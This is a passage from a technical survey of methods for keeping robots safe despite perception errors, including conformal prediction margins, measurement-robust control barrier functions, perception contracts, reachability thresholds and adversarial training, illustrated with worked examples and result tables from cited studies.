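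*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that must keep another robot in its camera's view. The network's errors are larger near the edge of the view, where they also matter more. The researchers therefore defined three zones by how close the robot was to losing sight of the other, and calibrated a margin for each from 450 simulated runs. They allowed the error to exceed the margin in up to 1% of runs in the most dangerous zone, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest. They calibrated each margin using the largest error in its zone during each run, so it covered a whole run rather than a single image.

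They tested each of four methods in 100 simulated trials:

| Margin | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One small margin, calibrated in the safest zone | 23% |
| One large margin, calibrated in the most dangerous zone | 73% |
| A separate margin for each zone | 95% |

The single large margin did worse than the separate ones because it often left the controller with no permitted action. The separate margins succeeded in 95% of test runs, but the guaranteed success rate was only 44%, because the permitted failure rates in the three zones add up to 56% (1% + 10% + 45%). The test result was much better than the guarantee because most errors in the safest zone do no harm. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration runs used the same controller as later runs, which is difficult to arrange exactly because the margin changes how the controller steers.

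Grouping by zone is convenient because the robot can work out its zone from its own estimates. Grouping people is harder because if the network mistakes a child for an adult, the robot uses the adult's margin. Engineers can avoid this by calculating a margin for each group and using the largest for everyone, but the robot will then make more unnecessary stops.

Margins are also harder to set for small groups. If 5% of 400 calibration examples involve wheelchair users, that group has 20 examples. The rank for 95% coverage is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the margin is the largest error in the group, and 20 examples are too few to set a 99% margin. Engineers also have to think of the groups in advance. They might set separate margins for children and adults but overlook people in reflective clothing. Using ever smaller groups also doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual case, which Andéol and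 colleagues note is impossible without further assumptions.

### When conditions change

If the conditions in use differ from those in the calibration data, the examples are no longer exchangeable and the stated coverage may be wrong. For example, if a robot is calibrated in a room with chairs, the guarantee does not apply in a room with glass tables. The margin stays the same in both rooms, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

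*Weighted* calibration corrects for a known change. Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from bright aisles and 10% from dim ones, but the robot will work equally in both. Engineers then count each dim image nine times as heavily as each bright one when they choose the margin. The method works if only the mix of aisles changes and not the errors within each kind. Engineers must know the new mix or estimate it well. The margin also depends on a small number of heavily weighted images, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of scene that is missing from the data.

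*Adaptive* calibration changes the margin while the robot is running. In a common version, the robot adjusts the error rate ε_t that it uses in the recipe after each estimate:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t).

Here ε is the target failure rate, γ is a small step size, and m_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin (a failure) and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, one failure lowers ε_t from 5% to 4.05%, which makes the margin larger. Each success raises ε_t by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 successes cancel one failure. Over a long period, the failure rate therefore approaches 5% even if conditions change.

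The robot has to find out soon afterwards whether each estimate was right. It can often do this when it predicts where a person will be in one second, because it can look again after that second. Checking an estimate of the person's present position is much harder, since the robot would need a second, better sensor. If no sensor detects a person, the miss is not counted as a failure, so the margin may shrink when it should grow. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average failure rate, so the failures may all occur in the first minutes after the lights go out.

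A third approach, *robust* conformal prediction, chooses a margin large enough for any conditions within a set distance of the calibration conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robot planning, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines it with repeated changes to the robot's policy. The robust approach needs no feedback during use, but engineers have to decide beforehand how much change in conditions to allow for. The guarantee does not apply if conditions change by more than that, but allowing for a great deal of change may make the margin too large to use.

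### How small an error rate the data can support

Even under ideal conditions, the amount of data limits the guarantee. The recipe gives a finite margin only if ε is at least 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration examples. To be 99% sure that the margin set from their particular calibration data achieves that rate, engineers need about 4.6 million.

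At the lowest failure rate the data can support, the margin equals the largest error in the data, so a single wrong label could make it enormous. If the score includes missed detections, one miss with no other box nearby could make the margin infinite, and the robot would never move. More data alone does not solve this, because if the network misses one person in a thousand, no finite margin can reduce the failure rate to one in a million.

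The error rate also depends on what counts as one case, and this differs between studies:

| Work | One case | Calibration cases | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | A room, from all positions | 400 | 0.25% |
| Suganda and Hu | A run, within one zone | up to 450 | 0.22% |
| Scarbro and colleagues | An image | 825 | 0.12% |
| Andéol and colleagues | An image | 2,500 | 0.04% |
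| Dong and colleagues | An obstacle | 5,000 | 0.02% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. At ten images a second, a margin that fails in 5% of images fails 1,800 times an hour on average. A margin that covers each obstacle with 95% probability has only a 60% chance of covering all of ten independent obstacles. At the same percentage, a guarantee for a whole room or run is much stronger than one for a single image, but engineers must use a new room or run for every calibration score.

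The standards for industrial robots limit dangerous failures to one in a million hours, but none of the percentages is a rate per hour. Suppose a robot enters six new rooms an hour. With the 85% guarantee, its perception could fail somewhere in 0.9 rooms an hour on average. Many of these failures would not cause a collision, but the engineers cannot work out how many from the guarantee. To meet the limit through the guarantee alone, the robot's perception could fail in only one room in six million. The engineers would need at least six million calibration rooms that have correctly labelled obstacles and represent the rooms where the robot will work.

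## Error margins in the controller's safety constraint

A planner can keep a robot out of an enlarged box, but the controller determines how fast the robot approaches it. Engineers can therefore also design the controller to allow for perception error, by tightening the rule that limits each movement. In most of this work, the rule is a control barrier function.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives a number for every state of the robot, where the state is a list of quantities such as position and speed. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must limit how fast h falls:

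rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

If the warehouse cart drives straight at a wall and h is the distance d to the wall, the distance falls at the cart's speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ γd. With γ = 1 per second, the cart may move at 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and at 0.5 m/s when 0.5 m away. If it starts 1 m away and always drives at the limit, it is 0.37 m from the wall after one second and 0.14 m after two, and it never reaches the wall. A larger γ allows a faster approach but needs better brakes. With γ = 3, the cart may move at 3 m/s when it is 1 m away, but it must slow down at 9 m/s², which is too much for most carts.

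A safety filter applies the rule many times a second by finding the permitted action closest to the intended one:

minimise ‖u − u_intended‖² subject to the rule,

where u is the action. If the planner asks for 0.8 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the filter changes nothing. At 0.5 m, it reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s.

For many robots, h changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)u, where x is the state and u is the action. A(x) is the rate when the robot takes no action, and B(x)u is the change in that rate due to the action. For the cart, A = 0 and B = −1.

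### Adding the perception error

The rule keeps the robot safe only if the filter receives the true state. If the network overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.3 m, the filter still allows 0.3 m/s at the moment the cart touches the wall.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the rule to allow for this. Suppose the estimated state x̂ is never further than ε from the true one. The filter then requires

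A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_γh + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

Each L is a *Lipschitz constant*, the most its term can change per unit change in the state. Because the true state is within ε of the estimate, A differs from its estimated value by at most εL_A, γh by at most εL_γh, and Bu by at most εL_B‖u‖. An action that satisfies the rule with these three bounds subtracted also satisfies it at the true state.

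For the cart, A and B are the same everywhere, so L_A and L_B are zero. The term γd changes by γ for every metre, so L_γh = γ. The tightened rule is −v − εγ ≥ −γd̂, or

v ≤ γ(d̂ − ε),

where d̂ is the estimated distance. With γ = 1 per second, d̂ = 1 m and ε = 0.3 m, the speed limit falls from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s, as if the wall stood 0.3 m nearer. In one dimension, the method therefore does the same as subtracting a margin from the estimated distance.

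If the network underestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the error adds to the 0.3 m margin and the cart stops 0.6 m short of the wall. Engineers checking in advance whether a place leaves enough room must allow for both, so Dean and colleagues' formula for the tolerable error includes a factor of two.

When the effect of an action depends on where the robot is, the term L_B‖u‖ makes the margin grow with the size of the action. Suppose a pillar stands almost straight ahead. Turning left takes the robot away from the pillar if the pillar is slightly to the right, and towards it if the pillar is slightly to the left. A position error therefore matters more the harder the robot turns, which a fixed distance around the pillar would not account for.

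Dean and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They first subtracted 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11°) from every tilt reading. The Segway left its safe range with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with a margin of ε = 0.2. They got the same result when they estimated the tilt and position from simulated camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. The largest error in the run with the margin was 0.201, slightly above the bound, but the Segway still stayed in its safe range.

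The model was a classical statistical model, not a deep network. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. If an estimated constant is too low, the margin will be too small, even if ε is right.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

If the estimated distance d̂ is less than ε, the cart's speed limit is negative and the cart has to back away. For example, if d̂ = 0.2 m and ε = 0.3 m, it must reverse at 0.1 m/s or more. If the cart cannot reverse, no action satisfies the constraint.

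Reversing doesn't help if there is another wall behind the cart. Suppose the cart is in the middle of 0.5 m of free space, with an estimated 0.25 m on each side. The constraint for the front wall requires it to reverse at 0.05 m/s or more, and the constraint for the back wall requires it to move forward at 0.05 m/s or more, so no speed satisfies both. Adding the two constraints shows that the cart needs at least 2ε of free space, here 0.6 m, for any speed to be allowed.

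A large ε can also make acting useless. Each unit of action improves the left side of the tightened rule by at most ‖B‖, but it also adds εL_B to the margin. Once εL_B is as large as ‖B‖, acting harder cannot help, and the rule has a solution only if doing nothing satisfies it. That may be true for a cart on a level floor, but a Segway that does nothing falls over. The theory allows actions of any size, so a robot whose motors have limits may have no permitted action even at a smaller ε.

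Engineers often deal with this by adding a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break the rule at a high penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this action may not keep the robot safe. For a cart, a protective stop seems better, since having no solution usually means the estimate is too poor for the space available.

### Where the error bound comes from

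The guarantee requires that no error ever exceeds ε. Dean and colleagues propose a simplified bound that depends on how much training data lies near the current state:

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n.

Here n is the number of training examples within a distance r of the state, L reflects how quickly the scene changes from one state to the next, and σ reflects the noise in the labels. With invented values of L = 1, r = 0.1 m and σ = 0.5 m, the bound is 0.20 m with 25 examples nearby, 0.35 m with four, and infinite with none.

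Engineers can solve the formula for the number of examples needed in each place, then collect the most data where the constraint allows the least error instead of spreading it evenly. However, the formula comes from a method that averages nearby training examples, which deep networks do not do. It also assumes that each image determines the state. If a crate hides a worker completely, the image is the same wherever she stands behind it, so data of this kind cannot reveal her position.

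A single ε for all states can make the safety margin larger than necessary in some of them. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system that must keep its position below 5.0, with a sensor that reads about 10% too high. A fixed bound would have to cover an error of about 0.51 everywhere, although the error near position zero is only about 0.01. The paper compares two filters that estimate the position and its uncertainty from the readings. The system stopped at 4.636 with the filter that ignored the bias, and could go up to 4.958 with the one that modelled it. The true position did not pass the limit with either filter in 100 runs.

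The bias was on the safe side in this test, because it made the system appear closer to the limit than it was. If the sensor had read 10% too low, the filter that ignored the bias would presumably have let the system go past the limit.

Engineers can also fit the bound to calibration data. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bound to tighten the constraints of a planner rather than a barrier function. A network reduces each image to a few numbers that are useful for control, and the researchers measure how far those numbers are from the values expected at the true state. They then fit a smooth curve above the errors, so the bound can be larger in some places than in others. The planner calculates a *tube*, the region containing every position the robot could reach given the bounded errors, and chooses a path whose whole tube avoids the obstacles.

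For a simulated car in a car park, they tested the fitted bound on 500 randomly chosen states:

| Calibration examples | Errors within the bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 250 | 97.4% |
| 500 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 99% |

Tripling the data from 500 to 1,500 examples brought no improvement. The fitting method penalizes errors above the curve but still allows a few, so more data alone may never bring the coverage to 100%.

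An error bound that varies from place to place also lets the planner avoid areas where errors are larger. When the camera's view of the middle of the car park was blocked, errors there were larger, so the planner took the car around that area. The car broke a constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.5% for a planner that assumed accurate observations. Another planner, which looked for better views but did not tighten its constraints, failed in 55.9% of runs.

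Leeman and colleagues also drove a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through an office using its own camera. They used a constant error bound of 0.05, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the trajectory. The bound applies to the numbers the network extracts, which mix position and heading, so it is not simply 5 cm. The robot avoided the furniture in all three runs. At five images a second, an error would exceed the bound about once every 100 seconds on average, and each run lasted about 12 seconds. The runs may well have included no such error, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one occurs.

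The proof requires every error to be within the bound. It also requires a term for approximating the robot's motion by linear equations, which the researchers left out of their implementation for simplicity. They advise recalibrating the bound for each new environment, because it is most reliable near the calibration data. Unlike conformal prediction, the fitted curve has no stated probability of covering the next error.

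### Trials on a four-legged robot

A barrier function can allow for uncertainty by tightening the rule at the estimated state, as Dean and colleagues do, or by requiring one action that is safe for every possible state. Rober, Jia and How (2026) argue in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that each method has a typical weakness near obstacles. As the error grows, filters that tighten the rule tend to allow collisions, and a valid version of Dean and colleagues' function may be impossible to find. Filters that look for one action for all states tend to hesitate, because if the pillar could be slightly to the left or right, no turn is safe in both cases.

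The first method takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the rule that does not depend on the action, but calculates the action's effect only at the estimated state. The chosen action could be unsafe if its effect is different at the true state. The filter can check afterwards whether the action satisfies the rule by enough to cover that difference. If it does, the action is safe for every possible state.

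The second method replaces the worst-case calculation with a small network that outputs the size of the margin. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case calculation, then trains in simulated runs with penalties for getting too close to obstacles and for changing the intended action. This margin is faster to calculate and less conservative, but it has no formal guarantee.

They compared the methods in 1,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, past an obstacle. With the error setting at 0.3, the results included these:

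| Filter | Unsafe flights | Out of time | Average time to goal | Calculation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive margin at the estimate | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One action for all states | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case without the action | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

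The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' function, so it doesn't show how much the new methods improve on it.

The researchers tested the learned margin on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and reported the trials in August 2026. The robot had to walk past two obstacles. It estimated its position from its leg movements and motion sensors, and in earlier runs it had underestimated the distance walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways bias of 15 cm. They recorded a collision whenever motion capture showed the robot's centre inside a zone around an obstacle. The zone allowed for the size of the robot's body.

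| Filter | Collisions with first obstacle | Collisions with second obstacle | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 1 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The sideways bias led to the collision with the first obstacle. By the second obstacle, the robot was much further along its path than estimated, and it turned too late.

Ten trials are too few to rule out chance. If both filters had the same collision rate, all three collisions would still occur with the standard filter about one time in ten. The simulations make chance a less likely explanation. More importantly, the researchers knew about both errors and set the bound to cover them, including the growth of the drift during each trial. The trials therefore test the filter with a correct ε, not with an unmeasured bias. They also did not use a neural network to process camera images.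 Such a network's errors can change abruptly from one scene to the next, whereas drift builds up gradually.

### Margins that grow on unfamiliar inputs

A bound measured on familiar scenes may be far too small for unfamiliar ones. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, let the margin grow when the input looks unfamiliar. Their filter needs an *uncertainty score*, a number that should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. They divide each error in the calibration data by its score, take the largest ratio, and calculate

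margin = largest ratio × current score.

They tried two scores. The first measures how much the networks in a *deep ensemble* disagree. The ensemble here has five networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The second score, *SCOD*, needs only one network. It compares how sensitive the network's output is to its learned settings on the new input and on the training data.

With SCOD, the largest ratio for distance was about 0.037 m per unit of score. Familiar inputs scored 4.3 on average, which gives a typical margin of 0.16 m. Unfamiliar inputs scored roughly 2.5 times as high, so their typical margin was about 0.4 m. The researchers combined the distance margin with a similar margin for the obstacle's direction and used the result as ε in Dean and colleagues' rule.

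They tested the filter on a simulated racing car, one tenth of full size, with a laser scanner. They had trained its network on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, then gave it squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each filter had 1,000 runs:

| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance error within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | no margin |
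| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Adaptive margin, deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

With SCOD, the margin was smaller than the distance error almost 80% of the time (last column), yet the car never collided. The guarantee therefore cannot explain the lack of collisions. One possible reason is that the barrier function mainly limited the car's heading, so a margin smaller than the distance error could still turn the car far enough away. Such a margin might not be enough with a different barrier function or for a cart approaching a wall.

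The results also depended on which calibration examples the researchers used. For the successful margin, they calculated the worst case after excluding examples with unusual scores, about 15% of the total, because a very low score can make the ratio enormous. When they kept nearly all the examples, the largest ratio for distance more than doubled and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera to detect a cube in fog after training on clear views of a sphere. It collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either adaptive margin. The robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that stopped it completely would have done equally well.

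The method works only if the score rises when the network is wrong. Both scores separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well, but the researchers had chosen unfamiliar inputs with very different shapes and lighting. A worker in unusual clothing would change the image less and could produce a large error with a low score. Each test also had a single obstacle that was always present, so neither test involved a missed detection.

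### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the controller and ask which errors it can tolerate. A *perception contract* sets out the answer as a list of acceptable readings for each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- *Correctness*: if the controller receives any acceptable reading, the robot stays safe.
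- *Conformance*: the network's readings are always acceptable, in every safe state and in every environment that the contract covers.

The first condition concerns the controller and the robot's motion, which engineers can often analyse mathematically. Only the second condition concerns the network, so the contract turns the margin into a requirement that engineers can check against labelled images.

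For the cart, suppose the top speed is 2 m/s and the filter applies v ≤ γ(d̂ − 0.3 m) with γ = 1 per second. At a true distance of 2 m or more, even the top speed is safe, so every reading is acceptable, including no detection at all. Below 2 m, the network must detect the wall and may overestimate its distance by at most 0.3 m. Underestimates are always acceptable because they only slow the cart down. (A real contract would also allow for delays and braking.)

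This requirement is more useful than an average accuracy or a minimum IoU because it shows where missed detections matter, which direction of error matters, and how much the network must improve if engineers want a smaller margin. With a margin of 0.1 m, the cart could approach the wall faster, but the network could overestimate the distance by only 0.1 m.

Miao and colleagues list earlier work that used contracts to analyse lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight. In the lane-keeping work, the researchers proved correctness by analysing the control program, but they used only data to check that the network conformed to the contract. Conformance is still the difficult part, because a contract specifies what the network must satisfy but doesn't ensure that the network satisfies it.

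### Correcting perception at run time

A contract lists the acceptable readings for each true state, but a moving robot has only the reading. In work posted in September 2026, Miao and colleagues reverse the contract by finding, for each reading, all the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were true. If the cart's network reports 1.0 m and can be off by up to 0.3 m, the true distance is between 0.7 and 1.3 m. The controller uses 0.7 m, which gives the same speed limit as the tightened barrier function.

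Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that had to stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car in front. One network detected the car and another the lane. A third network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, produced the set of possible states for each reading. The tests combined three roads, three steering methods and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen because they were severe.

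All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and in those cases the drive took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the car still left its lane or hit the car in front.

In all 12 failures, the true state was outside the third network's set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%. Like a fixed ε, the correction loses its guarantee when an error is larger than the data suggested.

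The correction's success also depended on the steering method. With the same perception networks, it made all 15 difficult cases safe for one method, 12 for another and 6 for the third. Engineers therefore cannot judge whether a network is good enough without considering the controller that will use it.

The method also needs a clear ranking of risk, in which an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. Such a ranking works for distance, because braking for a car 10 m ahead is also safe if the car is 15 m ahead. It works less well for steering, because if a car could be near either edge of its lane, the two cases need opposite corrections and neither is simply riskier.

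In principle, a reversed contract can allow for missed detections by treating "nothing detected" as a reading. The possible states for that reading then include every position in which the network might miss a person. If the network sometimes misses people 1 m away, the cart with γ = 1 per second could never exceed 1 m/s, even in an empty aisle.

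## Margins for learned policies and learned safety estimates

An error margin in a barrier function applies to an estimate of something measurable, such as the distance to a wall. A learned policy may contain no such estimate, and a learned safety score may have no unit. Engineers can instead build the margin into training, or into the threshold a score must reach before the robot may act. Some researchers measure the margin as the number of wrong actions a robot can take and still be safe.

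### Reserves built in during training

Safety factors and safety margins both have counterparts in training, which Varshney and Alemzadeh express as formulas. Let θ stand for conditions that the designers are unsure of, such as the lighting. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h in those conditions, meaning its expected loss. R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that the designers could have chosen if they had known θ. Training then looks for the model h that minimises either

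max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), or

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

The ratio is the counterpart of a safety factor and the difference of a safety margin. They can favour different models, as these invented error rates show:

| Model | Bright aisles | Dim aisles | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1% | 10% | | |
| A | 1.5% | 18% | 1.8 | 8 points |
| B | 3% | 12% | 3.0 | 2 points |

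Model A scores better on the ratio, and model B scores better on the difference. For a robot, the difference seems the better guide, because it measures how many extra errors a model makes. Model A makes eight extra errors per hundred images in dim aisles, while model B never makes more than two. But both formulas compare a model only with the best one available, so a model could match the best and still be wrong on 10% of dim images. Designers also seldom know R*(θ) for a deep network, so they would have to estimate it, for example by training a separate network for each condition.

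Designers more often build in a reserve by randomising the physics of the simulator in which the policy learns. Each simulated run draws its load, floor friction and motor delay at random from set ranges. Suppose the warehouse cart will carry at most 50 kg. If its policy still drives safely with 100 kg, the policy has a safety factor of 2 for load. This is one of the few reserves for a learned policy that have a clear physical meaning.

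However, this kind of training normally rewards the average result over all runs. A policy can do badly at 100 kg and still score well, so designers have to test the extremes separately. The reserve also covers only the quantities the simulator varies. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues warned in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) that small differences between training and test conditions can disrupt neural network policies, and that a simulator always differs somewhat from the real robot.

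### Adversarial training on a robot

*Adversarial training* builds in a reserve against small changes to the input. For each training example x_i with the correct answer y_i, the training program looks for the most harmful small change and trains the network f on the changed input:

minimise (1/n) Σ max L(f(x̃), y_i), where x̃ is within ε of x_i.

For camera images, ε is the most that any colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. People cannot see a change of 2.

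The benefit can cost a good deal of ordinary accuracy. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the method on a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One of its networks recognised the gestures that switched the following on and off. They compared three versions of this network in seven scenarios:

| ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Gestures misread, switching the robot on or off |
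|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

Another network turned 541 laser distances into one of seven movements. The researchers used a stricter form of the method, which proves that the network never selects forward movement when something is within 20 cm of the robot's front. Level 1 covered cases where at least three neighbouring laser beams measured a distance that short. Level 2 required only one such beam, and level 3 also allowed a wider range of readings from the other beams.

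| Guarantee | Accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a guarantee completed every scenario, but the researchers could construct laser readings that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks were immune to this but failed in ordinary places such as a narrow hallway. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while the robot was moving forward, so the training seems to have made decisions close to the forbidden ones worse. With only seven scenarios, the difference between completing seven and completing five could be chance. The 18 misread gestures are stronger evidence of danger, because a robot that starts without a command may hit someone.

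The 20 cm is a true distance margin, which was possible because the network's input was a list of distances. A simple check on the laser readings could have blocked forward movement in the same cases without retraining the network or lowering its accuracy.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, a follow-up with 456 models, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tried five improvements, including larger networks and newer training methods. In simulated driving, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in familiar seasons without a crash. No network trained against large changes could drive safely, and no adversarially trained network could handle autumn and night scenes, which were missing from the training data.

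The gap was narrower for gestures. The best adversarially trained model was a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. It was right on 88.9% of new images and 89.7% of attacked ones. A small vision transformer with ordinary training was right on 94.1% and 0.8%. The researchers still concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the benefit by an order of magnitude. They also cite others' work in which training with mild attacks improved the ordinary accuracy of vision transformers.

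These networks were small by current standards, so the loss may now be smaller, but designers still have to measure it on the robot. The laser network with the strongest guarantee completed no scenario, so designers who ranked the networks by strength of guarantee would have chosen it.

### Scores for whether a robot can still be saved

A safety filter can leave the policy unchanged and take over only when necessary. To do this, it needs a score for how safe the current state is, and many filters use a *reachability value*. Let l(x) be the distance between the robot and the nearest failure in state x, with negative numbers for states in which it has already failed. The value is the smallest distance that will occur from now on if the robot does its best to avoid failure:

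V(x) = max over possible actions of (min over time of l).

For a cart driving towards a wall, the best action is to brake as hard as possible. If d is its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its greatest deceleration, the value is V = d − v²/(2a), ignoring delays. An exact value of this kind is a safety margin in metres. At 2 m/s, with a = 2.5 m/s², the cart needs 0.8 m to stop. If it is 1 m from the wall, it can still stop with 0.2 m to spare, which is its value. If it is only 0.7 m away, its value is −0.1 m and it will hit the wall whatever it does.

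The filter lets the policy act freely while the value is positive and takes over when the value reaches zero. Fisac and colleagues used such a filter while a quadrotor learned to fly up and down near the ground, and the quadrotor never crashed. They also note that if designers assume large errors in their model of the robot's motion, few states count as safe, but if they assume small errors, the guarantee may not hold for the real robot.

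The usual way to calculate V exactly uses a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points. Three cars, each with a position in two dimensions and a heading, have nine quantities and need 10¹⁸ points. The method becomes impractical beyond about five quantities (Lin and Bansal, 2023, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*), so researchers train networks to approximate V.

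Errors in the approximation matter most when the true value is near zero, because only the sign decides whether the filter acts. If the true value is −0.1 m and the network's estimate is 0.2 m too high, the filter treats the state as safe even though the robot can no longer avoid failure. If the true value were 2 m, the same error would not change the filter's decision.

### Raising the threshold above zero

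Lin and Bansal correct for these errors by raising the threshold from zero to a positive level, δ. They choose states at random and simulate what happens from each one when the robot follows the safe policy that it has learned. If δ is the highest learned value of any state that ends in failure, the filter rejects all the failures they found. An invented example with six states shows the cost:

| State | Learned value | Smallest distance in simulation |
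|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 m | 0.35 m |
| B | 0.30 m | 0.22 m |
| C | 0.22 m | −0.05 m |
| D | 0.15 m | 0.10 m |
| E | 0.08 m | −0.03 m |
| F | 0.05 m | 0.04 m |

With a threshold of zero, the filter accepts all six states, although the robot fails from C and E. A threshold just above 0.08 m excludes E but also F, which was safe. Because the estimate for C is so far off, excluding C as well requires a threshold just above 0.22 m, almost three times as high, which also excludes D.

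Six simulations prove very little about other states. Suppose engineers simulate N random states above the threshold and k of them end in failure. With confidence 1 − β, the share of unsafe states above the threshold is then at most ε, where

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β.

If there are no failures, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = β. To be 99% sure that at least 99.9% of the states are safe, engineers therefore need about 4,600 simulations without a failure. Lin and Bansal also derive this bound from conformal prediction.

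The formula allows engineers to accept a few failures in exchange for a lower threshold. In a simulation of three cars that had to avoid each other, allowing no failures gave a guarantee that at least 99.999% of the states in a region with a volume of 0.56 were safe. Accepting some failures increased the volume by 45%, to 0.81. It also lowered the guarantee to 99.974%, a 26-fold increase in the permitted share of unsafe states.

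Sometimes no useful threshold exists. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, Lin and Bansal found no region that was 99.99% safe. After they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, they found one with a volume of 0.19.

These percentages apply to states chosen at random from the whole region, but a robot does not visit states at random. A filter that lets the policy continue right up to the threshold may keep the robot near the boundary, where wrong estimates are probably most common. The simulations must also match the real robot, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to later work. A state just above a raised threshold of 0.22 m doesn't necessarily have 0.22 m to spare, because the guarantee is only that most states above the threshold do not end in failure.

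### Learned barrier functions

Researchers also train networks to serve as control barrier functions, but *SEEV* (2024) warns that a trained network may not ensure safety. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, and an exact proof has to check each relevant piece, which is still intractable for systems with many state variables. The method in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead passes upper and lower bounds through the network, and can verify larger networks than the solver-based methods it was compared with.

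Such bounds can be loose, and engineers may then have to reject a safe function. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) therefore use conformal prediction in *CPED-NCBFs* to check barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. They tested the method on a point mass and a unicycle model, which are much simpler than most robots. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) uses a similar check for a learned value function in a controller that must both perform well and stay safe.

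A check on samples is easier to apply to large networks than a proof, but it leaves a small share of states that may be unsafe. Both methods still require an allowance for perception error.

### Confidence thresholds and human judgement

Some filters use a network that predicts from a camera image whether an intended action is safe. In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) let the robot continue only if the network's confidence is above a threshold. Because raw confidence scores are unreliable, they group labelled examples by score and calculate a confidence interval for the share of correct predictions in each group. The lower end of the interval is the cautious value to use.

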